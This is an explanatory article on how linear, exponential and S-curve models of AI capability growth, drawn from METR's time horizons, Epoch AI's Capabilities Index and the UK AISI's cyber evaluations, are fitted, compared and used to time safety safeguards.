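# Exponential and linear models of AI capability growth and their use in safety planning

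## Linear growth, exponential growth and the measures of AI capability

In a linear model of AI capability growth, capability rises by the same amount in each equal period, while in an exponential model it multiplies by the same factor. Safety planners use these models to project past measurements forward because safeguards, such as monitoring systems, better protection against theft of AI models and new laws, may take months or years to prepare. The two models can give very different dates for when AI will reach the capability that makes a safeguard necessary.

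"Capability" here means what tests show an AI system can do. It has no natural unit, so researchers use proxies. Two of the best known are METR's time horizon and Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. Researchers usually report that the time horizon grows exponentially and the index grows roughly linearly, although both track the same leading AI models.

### The curves

Linear growth follows the formula

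y = a + bt

where y is the measured quantity, t is the time since the first measurement, a is the value at the start and b is the amount that each unit of time adds. Water from a steadily running tap fills a tank in this way. Exponential growth follows

y = a · 2^(t/D)

where D is the doubling time, the time the quantity takes to double. After one doubling time the value is 2a, after two it is 4a, and after ten it is 1,024a. A shorter doubling time means a higher growth rate. Savings at compound interest are the familiar case: at 7 per cent a year they double in about ten years. The larger the sum, the more it gains each year, and this proportion between size and growth is what sets an exponential apart from other curves that bend upwards.

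Exponential growth can be slow, although in everyday speech "exponential" often just means "fast". A quantity that doubles every fifty years grows exponentially but very slowly, and steep linear growth can stay ahead of it for a long time. Exponential growth always overtakes linear growth eventually.

Early measurements may not be enough to tell whether growth is linear or exponential. Suppose a measure of capability is 1 hour at the start and 2 hours six months later. A straight line that gains one hour every six months passes exactly through both points, and so does an exponential curve that doubles every six months.

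| Months since first measurement | Linear (hours) | Exponential (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 |
| 12 | 3 | 4 |
| 18 | 4 | 8 |
| 24 | 5 | 16 |
| 36 | 7 | 64 |
| 60 | 11 | 1,024 |

A third measurement at month 12 would distinguish linear from exponential growth only if its error were well under an hour. By month 36 the difference would be unmistakable, but much of the time to prepare would have passed.

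Growth can also follow curves that are neither linear nor exponential. An S-curve (called a sigmoid or logistic curve in technical writing) starts out exponential, passes an inflection point and levels off towards a ceiling, as a colony of bacteria does when its food runs short. Hyperbolic growth eventually outpaces exponential growth because its doubling times keep shrinking, and its formula reaches infinity at a finite date. If the first doubling takes twelve months, the second six, the third three and so on, infinitely many doublings fit into two years. No real quantity can become infinite, so the formula must fail before that date.

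### The logarithmic axis

On an ordinary chart axis, equal distances stand for equal amounts, and the step from 1 to 2 is as tall as the step from 10 to 11. On a logarithmic axis equal distances stand for equal factors. The step from 1 to 2 is then as tall as the step from 2 to 4, or from 512 to 1,024. Taking logarithms of the exponential formula shows what happens to the curve:

log₂ y = log₂ a + t/D

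This has the same form as the linear formula, with a slope of 1/D. An exponential is therefore a straight line on a logarithmic axis, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time. Linear growth appears on that axis as a curve that flattens, because the step from 10 to 11 is only about a seventh as high as the step from 1 to 2.

A straight line on a chart shows growth by a constant amount if the vertical axis is linear, and by a constant factor if it is logarithmic. A reader can't tell which without checking the axis. The two columns of the table correspond to these two kinds of growth.

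### METR's time horizon

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit organisation that tests what AI systems can do. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI system can complete with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity and times them on a set of tasks. It then gives an AI system the same tasks and uses the system's successes and failures to estimate the task length at which it would succeed half the time.

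One such task, speeding up a Python program using a graphics processor, takes a human specialist about eight hours, according to a summary of the paper, *Review Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. Roughly speaking, a system that completes half the tasks of this length has a time horizon of eight hours.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that an eight-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the task, not how long the system can work alone, and that AI systems typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The chance of success also varies between tasks at the horizon, rather than being 50% for each. METR ran OpenAI's GPT-5 repeatedly on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, which is close to that model's horizon. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on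 another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The task also has to be one connected piece of work. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a thousand separate one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could each solve one. The human in the comparison is closer to a new hire or a freelancer than to someone who already knows the project and would often be quicker.

In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) lists values of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). On a linear axis one metre tall, with 12 hours at the top, GPT-3.5 would sit less than a millimetre above the bottom, GPT-4 at about half a centimetre and GPT-5 at 25 centimetres.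 The curve would look nearly flat at first and then rise steeply. As Lee points out, METR's chart uses a logarithmic axis instead. On that axis, the same models follow roughly a straight line through ten and a half doublings.

METR reports exponential growth. Its original paper estimated a doubling time of about seven months since 2019 and left open whether growth had sped up from 2024. METR also tried fitting a straight line and a hyperbola to the models released up to March 2025, but the exponential fitted much better than either. It did not choose an S-curve because it had seen no slowing, and without slowing, tiny differences between measurements would produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

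The highest of these values are uncertain. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks, leaving few unsolved tasks with which to estimate its upper limit. In May 2026 METR added a notice that values above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an account in MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities still follow an exponential in this assessment, but work that calls for judgment lags behind coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful.

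### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, starts from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems with a score, say from 0 to 100 per cent. On most benchmarks, early models score near zero and the best models score near 100 a few years later, after which the test can no longer tell good models from better ones. No single benchmark therefore covers the whole history of AI progress.

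The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks, 41 according to Epoch AI, into a single scale, much as an IQ score summarizes performance across many different tests. When the same models have taken two benchmarks, their scores show which is harder, and these overlaps link the old, easy tests to the new, hard ones. A model earns a higher ECI by doing better on harder benchmarks. Each benchmark also gets a difficulty on the same scale. According to Epoch AI, a model whose ECI equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it.

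The units of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150, and it could as well have picked 0 and 1. GPT-5's score is 15 per cent higher, but that does not mean it is 15 per cent more capable, and it makes no sense to speak of the ECI doubling. Only differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch intends a gain of ten points to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, whether from 100 to 110 or from 140 to 150. That is a strong claim about a scale built from test scores, and planners should not take it for granted.

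The best models' ECI scores, plotted against release date, rise in a line that is only roughly straight. For data since 2023, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that two straight lines predicted later results better than one. The second line covers reasoning models, which appeared in 2024 and work through intermediate steps before they answer. It starts with a jump and climbs two to three times as steeply as the first.

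The trend may have bent again since then. METR spent eleven weeks with internal data at Anthropic, and 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that the line through the company's own test scores became about twice as steep around October 2025. METR's best guess is that, on easily measured tasks, Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to a notice at the top of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

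### The same models on two scales

METR and Epoch can agree about how fast AI is improving even though METR's time horizon grows exponentially and Epoch's index, the ECI, grows linearly. Epoch AI notes that when it launched the index, a gain of five ECI points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. If that relationship holds and the ECI rises by b points a year, the time horizon doubles every 5/b years. Ten points a year would correspond to a doubling time of six months. The 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 would correspond to four doublings, or a time horizon sixteen times as long.

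The ECI behaves much like the logarithm of the time horizon, so a straight line in the ECI and an exponential in the time horizon can describe the same history. When comparing trends, Epoch AI takes the logarithm of METR's figures before fitting any curve, which turns METR's exponential into a straight line, like the ECI's. One of the curves Epoch fitted to the logged figures is an "exponential", but in hours that curve is a double exponential, which grows far faster than METR's standard trend. "Linear" and "exponential" therefore describe a curve on a stated scale, and neither has a definite meaning when applied to "AI progress" without one.

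The choice between the two charts may therefore matter less for predicting dates than it seems. Suppose one analyst extends the ECI in a straight line at ten points a year, and another extends the time horizon with a doubling time of six months. If both count five ECI points as one doubling, they predict the same date for any given capability. The dates differ when someone extends the time horizon in hours along a straight line, as in the middle column of the table, when the trend bends, or when five ECI points no longer correspond to one doubling.

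### The planner's questions

A safety planner needs three answers from any of these curves. The first is when AI systems will reach the danger threshold, the capability level at which a given safeguard has to be in place. If, for example, the threshold were 16 hours on the made-up measure in the table, the exponential curve would reach it in month 24 and the straight line in month 90.

A careful planner picks a warning level in advance, a capability below the danger threshold at which preparation must begin. The warning time is the time between reaching that level and reaching the threshold. If the warning level is 4 hours, exponential growth reaches it in month 12 and leaves twelve months of warning, while linear growth reaches it in month 18 and leaves six years.

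Planners also need to know whether the warning time is longer than the response time, which is the time needed to notice the warning, decide, and put the safeguard in place. If the response takes 18 months, a planner can wait for the warning under linear growth, but under exponential growth the safeguard would be ready six months too late.

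## Choosing the measure and its scale

Before a planner can estimate when AI will reach a danger threshold, someone has to choose a measure of capability and its scale. METR and Epoch AI both estimate an ability for each model on the same kind of scale, but METR then converts that ability into hours, which is why its time horizon grows exponentially while Epoch AI's ECI grows roughly linearly.

### The two formulas

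In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the chance that an AI system completes a task is

P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the length of the task, measured as the time a skilled human needs to complete it, h is the system's time horizon, and β is a slope that sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Since σ(0) is one half, a system succeeds half the time on tasks whose length equals its horizon. METR measures or estimates t, then finds the h and β that best fit the system's record of successes and failures.

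The formula is easier to read in odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A chance of 80% is odds of 4 to 1. Rearranged, the formula becomes

log(P/(1 − P)) = β(log h − log t), or P/(1 − P) = (h/t)^β

If β is 1, a system with an eight-hour horizon has even odds of succeeding on an eight-hour task, odds of 4 to 1 on a two-hour task and odds of 1 to 4 on a 32-hour task. The left side of the first equation is the log-odds of success. For a given slope, adding a fixed amount to log h raises the log-odds equally for tasks of every length, so log h can serve as a measure of the system's ability.

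Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives a nearly identical formula for the ECI:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability (which Epoch publishes as its ECI), D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. The score runs from 0 to 1. Benchmarks of equal difficulty can have different slopes. For a model's score to go from 20% to 80%, its ECI must rise by about 35 points on WeirdML, a test of machine-learning programming, but by only about 13 on ARC-AGI, a test made of abstract puzzles.

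C corresponds to log h in METR's formula, and D to log t. Both formulas come from item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had taken different exams. METR bases a task's difficulty on how long people take to do it, whereas Epoch infers a benchmark's difficulty from AI models' scores. Epoch can therefore combine benchmarks that lack human completion times, which METR's method cannot use. But Epoch's result has no natural unit, while METR's is in hours.

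METR's published number is h, not log h. Going from log h to h means exponentiating, and that step turns a straight line into an exponential. Take an invented AI system that gains two units of ability every year, with β equal to 1:

| Year | Ability (log-odds on a one-hour task) | Success on one-hour tasks | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 2% | 1 minute |
| 1 | −2 | 12% | 8 minutes |
| 2 | 0 | 50% | 1 hour |
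| 3 | 2 | 88% | 7.4 hours |
| 4 | 4 | 98% | 55 hours |

In this system, ability rises linearly, while the time horizon multiplies by 7.4 every year. The success rate on one-hour tasks follows an S-curve. It grows sixfold in the first year, gains 38 percentage points in each of the next two, and then levels off as it approaches 100%. Three analysts could therefore report exponential growth, linear growth and a slowdown, all from accurate measurements of the same system.

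### Success half the time or four times in five

A 50% horizon suits statisticians, because the middle of the curve is where the data pin it down best. Few people would rely on a tool that fails every second time, so METR also publishes an 80% horizon. The formula gives one from the other:

80% horizon = h · (1/4)^(1/β)

If β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. In METR's original paper, the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% ones, which corresponds to β between about 0.8 and 1.

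As long as β stays about the same from model to model, the 50% and 80% horizons differ by a constant factor and double at the same speed. METR measured doubling times of 207 days at 50% and 204 days at 80%. The choice of reliability therefore has little effect on the growth rate, but it considerably changes the date when AI reaches a given task length. A fivefold gap is 2.3 doublings, so at seven months per doubling, AI would reach that length at 80% reliability about 16 months after reaching it at 50%.

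That gap is uncertain because the logistic curve fits short tasks badly. It predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but AI systems sometimes fail them, and each failure makes the whole curve shallower. METR (2026) changed the data for Claude Opus 4.6 so that the model succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. Although this improved the model's results, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours. Other reasonable curves lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. A version with the same slope for all models best predicted results on unseen groups of tasks.

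Jonas Moss's *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026) argues for a much larger correction in the opposite direction, claiming that METR's figures overstate capability at 80% success by roughly a factor of ten. Tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, and Moss objects that METR's horizon describes a task of typical difficulty for its length. A system that completes the typical two-hour task 80% of the time will succeed less than 80% of the time across all two-hour tasks, because the hard ones lower its average more than the easy ones raise it. A planner who uses an 80% horizon should treat its level as much less certain than its growth rate. The data are even sparser above 80%, and METR declines to give horizons at 95% in its paper.

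### Lewis's case against every vertical axis

Whether growth in capability itself can be called linear or exponential depends on the kind of scale used to measure it. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026), a paper on testing AI, describes the four kinds that the psychologist S. S. Stevens distinguished in 1946. A nominal scale only labels things. An ordinal scale puts them in order, like finishing places in a race. On an interval scale, equal steps stand for equal amounts, so the rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius equals the rise from 20 to 30. A ratio scale, such as hours or kilograms, also has a true zero, which is needed for "twice as much" to mean anything. Calling growth linear requires at least an interval scale, and calling it exponential requires a ratio scale. Hours of human work measure time on a ratio scale, but they don't necessarily measure capability on one.

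Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that no available measure is even an interval scale of capability. He describes two inferences, one from the test result to the thing tested, such as skill at answering maths questions, and another from that skill to what people care about, such as being good at maths. Even if both inferences are imprecise, a higher score still suggests a better mathematician. But if one pupil gets six out of ten and another gets four, nobody concludes that the first is 50% better at maths. Claims about how much better someone is require both inferences to be nearly exact.

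Capability is easiest to measure in games, because being good at chess, for example, is almost the same as winning at it. Even in games, whether progress looks linear or exponential depends on the unit. In the Elo rating system, a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. If a program gains 100 points a year, its Elo rating grows linearly, but its odds of beating a fixed opponent (ignoring draws) grow exponentially, by a factor of about 1.8 a year.

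Lewis's objection to the ECI concerns its logistic function, which determines how many index points a given rise in benchmark score is worth. Under that function, going from 85% to 95% on a benchmark takes three times as large a gain in capability as going from 50% to 60%. Under a straight-line function, the two gains would be equal. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, assumed a roughly straight line away from the floor and ceiling. Lewis notes that when the paper compared the two functions, the logistic accounted for 86.4% of the variation in scores and the straight line for 86.8%. These fits are too close to establish which gains in capability are equal, so the answer depends on the choice of function.

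He grants that using a different function would mostly change small gaps between models and leave the overall trend intact. He is more concerned about the assumption that every benchmark's curve has the same shape apart from being shifted or stretched. Without that assumption, the data determine only the order of the models.

A result in the Rosetta Stone paper tests Epoch's hope that equal gains should be equally impressive. The paper estimates that capability may have risen twice as much between GPT-4 and GPT-5 as between GPT-3 and GPT-4, although many people found the later jump less impressive. It offers two explanations: several notable models came out between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and data on the oldest models are sparse. Lewis thinks the sizes of the jumps are only a product of the statistical model's assumptions.

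Exponential growth in the time horizon and linear growth in the percentage of METR's tasks completed are two ways of plotting the same results, although the time horizon looks safer because it has real units. Lewis found that the logarithm of the horizon rises almost linearly with the percentage of tasks a model completes, with each doubling of the horizon corresponding to about 6 more percentage points. METR's tasks run from about one second to 30 hours, a span of nearly 17 doublings, so if they were spread evenly over that span, each doubling would include about 6% of them. Lewis also suspects that the make-up of the tests explains part of the speed-up measured in 2024.

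### Human time as a unit of difficulty

Lewis argues that human completion time itself grows exponentially with difficulty. This responds to the objection that the exponential growth in hours is still a discovery, since METR timed people independently and found that AI systems could do tasks that took people exponentially longer. An adult recalls an answer from the times tables much faster than a child who hasn't memorised them can work it out. The same adult might need weeks with textbooks to answer an exam question for doctoral students in mathematics, who would be much faster. Lewis doubts that such enormous ratios of time reflect equally large ratios of ability. Studies of how long people take on test questions commonly fit a model in which ability and difficulty multiply the time rather than adding to it.

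In METR's data, the time people take on the same task can vary several-fold. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers of METR's code to fix the same problems, and METR estimates that 80% of single attempts take between about a third and three times the task's true length. If human time rises exponentially with difficulty, linear gains in ability would produce exponential growth in the time horizon.

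The length of a "two-hour task" therefore depends on who is timed. Timing faster people would divide all the task lengths, and every model's horizon, by roughly the same number. As Lewis accepts, this would not change the doubling time, but it would change the date at which models reach any threshold stated in hours. A factor of 5 to 18 is about two to four doublings, so a threshold of "one week of work" has to specify what kind of person is doing the work.

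Lewis then considers what would follow if capability were proportional to the horizon. Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% horizon of 293 minutes and Claude Opus 4.6 has one of 719, so the 426-minute step between them would exceed all the progress in the history of AI up to Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 was above the trend and its range of uncertainty was wide, and on the 80% horizon the same step is only 40% as large as everything before it. But any quantity that doubles every six months grows more in the latest seven months than in all earlier time.

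This argument relies on intuition, which Lewis admits could be wrong. Eyes and ears respond roughly to the logarithm of the intensity of light and sound, and people may judge ability in the same way.

A stronger reply is that employers pay for work by the hour. METR (2026) describes the horizon in terms of serial human labour, meaning work in which each step waits for the one before. A system that can take on twice as much of this work might fairly count as twice as useful, whatever that implies about its intelligence. Lewis calls this "not a crazy bid" but suggests that the horizon may relate to economic value as sprint times relate to a footballer's transfer fee. He notes that while the horizon climbed from about one hour to about five in 2025 and 2026, METR's studies of software engineers went from a productivity loss of around 20% with AI tools to a gain of around 20%, with many caveats.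 Conversely, the horizon curve did not bend when AI agents changed the way many programmers work.

Much of this dispute does not matter for dates, because stretching or squeezing an axis does not change the day on which a model passes a given level. A planner forecasting the next level needs a scale on which past progress was regular enough to extend, but equal steps on that scale need not represent equal gains in capability.

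Lewis's argument does count against reading amounts off a chart, such as "halfway to the danger threshold" or "twice as capable as last year". It also implies that a forecast depends heavily on whether its threshold is justified. Someone who extends the trend to a one-month horizon and expects AI to transform the economy at that point is assuming that the two are connected, and fitting the curve more carefully does not test that assumption.

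### Where equal multiples are not equal

A time horizon that grows from 3 minutes to 30 and later from 30 minutes to 5 hours grows tenfold both times, so the two steps look the same on METR's logarithmic axis. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) show that the first step is much easier. The two Berkeley statisticians reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. METR's formula assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. *CurveShift* (2026), a study of whether a single number can capture the progress of AI agents, relies on an earlier finding of the same relationship. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the shape of this relationship from the data. They replaced the logarithm with a spline, a flexible curve that could bend but never turn downwards, and used the same spline for all 26 systems.

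In their main model the log-odds that system j completes task i are

α_j − βθ_i, with θ_i = f(log₂ t_i) + deviations

where α_j is the ability of the system (not the benchmark slope in Epoch's formula), θ_i is the difficulty of the task for AI, and f is the spline that converts human time into difficulty. The deviations allow a task, or a family of similar tasks, to be harder or easier than its length suggests.

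The fitted spline is close to a straight line over most of its range but nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes, where tasks that take people longer are hardly any harder for AI. A small gain in ability is therefore enough to raise a system's horizon from 2 minutes to 30. Systems with horizons of 4 and 15 minutes have nearly the same chance of success on a task of any given length.

To check that the spline was not just fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups, fitted the model on four and predicted results on the fifth. The spline was more accurate than the straight-line version on all twelve measures. Most of the improvement came from GPT-4-era systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of their corrected horizons fell outside METR's 95% ranges. The two curves nearly coincide for the strongest systems, so the correction changes the earlier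 part of the trend more than its latest values.

Nguyen and Fithian write of the exponential rise that "we do not challenge it here". Neither they nor METR uses release dates to estimate horizons, so the method does not force horizons to grow exponentially over time. They plotted the abilities α_j directly, rescaled to fit METR's chart, and these matched METR's horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996), more closely than their own corrected horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be showing ability on a log-odds scale, with the labels in minutes and hours only roughly right. Nguyen and Fithian's estimates of task difficulty also depend on the logistic function, so Lewis's doubts about equal steps apply to them too.

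The flat stretch matters to planners because it shortens warning time. With steady gains in ability, a warning level at 3 minutes and a danger threshold at 30 minutes would have left far less time than levels at 30 minutes and 5 hours. The suite stops at about 30 hours, and the two statisticians see no reason in advance why the near-straight line should continue for longer tasks. If another flat stretch lies between one week and one month of human work, the horizon could cross it in a few releases. If that stretch is steep instead, progress would appear to stall even while ability kept rising steadily.

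### Percentages, training loss and revenue

A percentage score is the simplest measure to plot but the worst for judging the shape of growth. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) recounts that METR introduced the time horizon partly because accuracy has an upper bound and so can't show whether growth is exponential. In the table above, the invented system's score on one-hour tasks rises more slowly over time, even though its ability grows as fast as before. A percentage still works when a safeguard concerns one fixed task, such as refusing a certain kind of request.

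Training loss measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. It has no nearby ceiling and falls in a regular way as developers use more computing power. Lewis compares it to human reaction time, which psychologists can measure precisely but which correlates weakly with intelligence. Similarly, a model with half the loss isn't twice as good at finding flaws in software.

Researchers who model AI systems speeding up AI research often track computing efficiency instead of intelligence. Ord (2026) observes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that this avoids the difficulty of measuring intelligence. But such a model describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour and leaves out any rise in intelligence.

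Revenue is a true ratio scale, and Lewis thinks economic figures are the least bad summary of general progress because people already know why they care about money and jobs. But these figures give poor warning of danger, because they lag, as he concedes, and a dangerous capability can exist inside a laboratory before anyone pays for it. A trend can also be unsafe to extrapolate even when it is measured in real units. One reader of his post calculated that Anthropic's revenue, on its current path, would equal the rest of the world's output in about three years.

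### Measuring what the safeguard depends on

The practical rule is to measure the quantity that the safeguard depends on, in its own units, rather than "AI capability" in general where possible. Suppose a government wants hospitals and power companies to strengthen their networks before AI systems can carry out long cyberattacks without an expert at the keyboard. The ECI would be a poor guide, since a model can gain points by getting better at mathematics. METR's horizon is more relevant but covers software work in general. The government needs to know how much attack work an AI system can complete on its own, and how reliably.

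The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, tracks a similar measure. In May 2026, its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported 80% time horizons for tasks that require a model to find and exploit weaknesses in a target system. Human experts provided times for over a third of the tasks, and AISI used expert estimates for the others. Models could use up to 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments they read and write, in each attempt. Under these conditions, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes.

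In November 2025, AISI estimated a doubling time of eight months at both 50% and 80% reliability. By February 2026, its estimate for the period since late 2024 was 4.7 months, and leaving out any single model kept the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's software tasks at the same reliability. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then performed well above the trend, and AISI could not tell whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

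For the imagined government, this series is far more useful than a general index. It measures the right activity in a unit that a security officer understands, and it showed a change of pace within months. But 80% may be the wrong reliability level. A hospital that uses AI to repair its own systems needs nearly every repair to work, whereas an attacker may need only one success. If attempts were independent, a system that succeeds half the time would have an 87.5% chance of at least one success in three tries. Attempts are far from independent, however. In METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs by one system on one task ended in all successes or all failures, while independence would predict about 60%. Failed attacks can also alert the defender. The 50% horizon is still a sensible second line on this government's chart, because it reaches any given task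 length before the 80% horizon does.

AISI fixes the token budget so that it can compare models across time. Without a cap, success rates are so high that no horizon can be calculated. But real attackers face no such limit. In other tests, AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens and expected performance to keep improving beyond that. Recent models gain the most from a larger budget, so results under the cap may understate both how capable models are and how fast they are improving.

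Even with the cap, the measure was close to its ceiling by May 2026. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt.

Isolated tasks also don't test whether a model can carry out a long attack. AISI tests that separately on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed one range, a 32-step attack called "The Last Ones", in 6 of 10 attempts, and a second range, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. These networks had no active defenders, and the models started with access to them. AISI states that its evidence does not show how well such capabilities would work against defended systems, or when AI will reach any particular threshold.

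A chart of the best models also doesn't show who can use them. Developers can restrict access to their closed models, but anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's controls. In internal tests, AISI found that open-weight models released between January and September 2025 were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier in cyber capability, and its later tests showed a narrower gap. If a safeguard works by limiting who may use the strongest models, the time it provides depends on that gap, so the planner needs to chart the gap as well.

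## Fitting the curves and testing them on later results

With a time horizon for each model, an analyst needs only one more step to get an exponential trend: plot the logarithm of each horizon against the model's release date and draw the straight line that lies closest to the points. If h is the horizon and d the release date in days, the line is

log₂ h = a + bd

The slope b is the number of doublings per day, so the doubling time is 1/b days. METR fits the line by least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances between the line and the points.

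Five models are enough to show the calculation. Their horizons come from a table that METR (2026) published in January:

| Model | Days since 14 March 2023 | Horizon (minutes) | log₂ of horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 0 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 237 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 713 | 60 | 5.9 |
| o3 | 764 | 121 | 6.9 |
| GPT-5 | 877 | 214 | 7.7 |

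The best line through these points rises by 0.00726 doublings a day, or one doubling every 138 days. Leaving out the first GPT-4 shortens that to 108 days, because the two versions of GPT-4 came out eight months apart with almost the same horizon, and a line that starts at the later version skips this flat stretch. In a short series, the choice of starting point can matter more than a twofold error in the latest measurement. If GPT-5's horizon were really twice as long, the doubling time would only fall from 138 to 127 days.

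### METR's doubling times

METR's own estimates depend on the starting year in the same way. The last two rows of this table come from Poleg, who charts METR's public results file and reports METR's fits to data up to April 2026.

| Estimate | Models since | Doubling time (days) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's 2025 paper | 2019 | 207 | 3.4-fold |
| METR, January 2026 | 2019 | 196.5 | 3.6-fold |
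| METR, January 2026 | 2023 | 130.8 | 6.9-fold |
| METR, January 2026 | 2024 | 88.6 | 17-fold |
| Poleg, data to April 2026 | 2019 | about 188 | 3.8-fold |
| Poleg, data to April 2026 | 2023 | about 129 | 7.1-fold |

Over two years, the horizon grows 13-fold at the slowest of the January rates and about 300-fold at the fastest. The three January lines describe the same history over different periods, so a planner could not use more precise measurements to decide which one to extend. The shortest period is the most up to date but has the fewest models. METR gives a range of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time in the fit since 2023 and no range for the fit since 2024.

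News reports often omit the year in which a fitted trend starts. For example, Newsroom America writes that METR's original plot showed a doubling every four months. The 2025 paper gave about seven months, and the four-month figure matches the fit to data since 2023.

METR also changed its task set in January 2026, increasing the total from 170 to 228 and the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. On the new set, the horizons of the two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%. Lower early values and higher late ones both steepen the line, and METR attributes to these shifts the drop in its estimate of the doubling time for the period since 2023, from 165 days to 131. The two fits use mostly the same models, but METR measured fewer of them on the new tasks. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution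 of difficulty. The much longer tasks that Kinniment and colleagues added in November 2026 change the mix again.

In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its statistical model. A penalty on steep success curves had made every curve slightly too shallow, which tended to shorten the horizons of weak models and lengthen those of strong ones. The correction lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 20%, or about a third of a doubling. Horizons doubled six and a half times between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, so the correction alone would lengthen the doubling time by only about 5%.

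Like the choice of whom to time, an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor leaves the doubling time unchanged. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's analysis with allowance for uncertainty in the human completion times, and doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation, which this helps explain. The horizons moved much more. Taking failed human attempts into account raised them by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, which would change the slope of the trend. If it did, the time estimates for those tasks would be too low, and the measured trend would be too slow.

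### An S-curve with its inflection in June 2025

METR's straight line fits well on a logarithmic axis, but a curve that levels off may fit too. In a preprint of February 2026, *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania fitted an S-curve to METR's results for 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 to OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max of November 2025. Their curve is

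h = γ · σ(δ₁d + δ₂)

where σ is the logistic function, γ is the ceiling, and δ₁ and δ₂ set the speed and timing of the rise. The inflection point fell on 6 June 2025, which would mean that the horizon had already begun to gain less each month. The mean squared error was 27.37, against 339.93 for METR's exponential. In everyday units, the S-curve typically missed by about 5 minutes and the exponential by about 18.

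That gap is weak evidence for the S-curve because of how the three researchers measured error. Suppose a curve puts an early model at 4 minutes instead of 2, and a recent model at 140 minutes instead of 170. In raw minutes the squared errors are 4 and 900, so the recent model counts 225 times as much. In doublings the errors are 1 and 0.28, so once squared, the early model counts about 13 times as much. Minimising errors in minutes therefore produces a curve that fits the newest models closely, almost regardless of how badly it describes GPT-2. METR minimised errors in the logarithm, so a twofold error counts the same at every date. Ge and colleagues scored both curves in minutes and acknowledge that the comparison is not fair.

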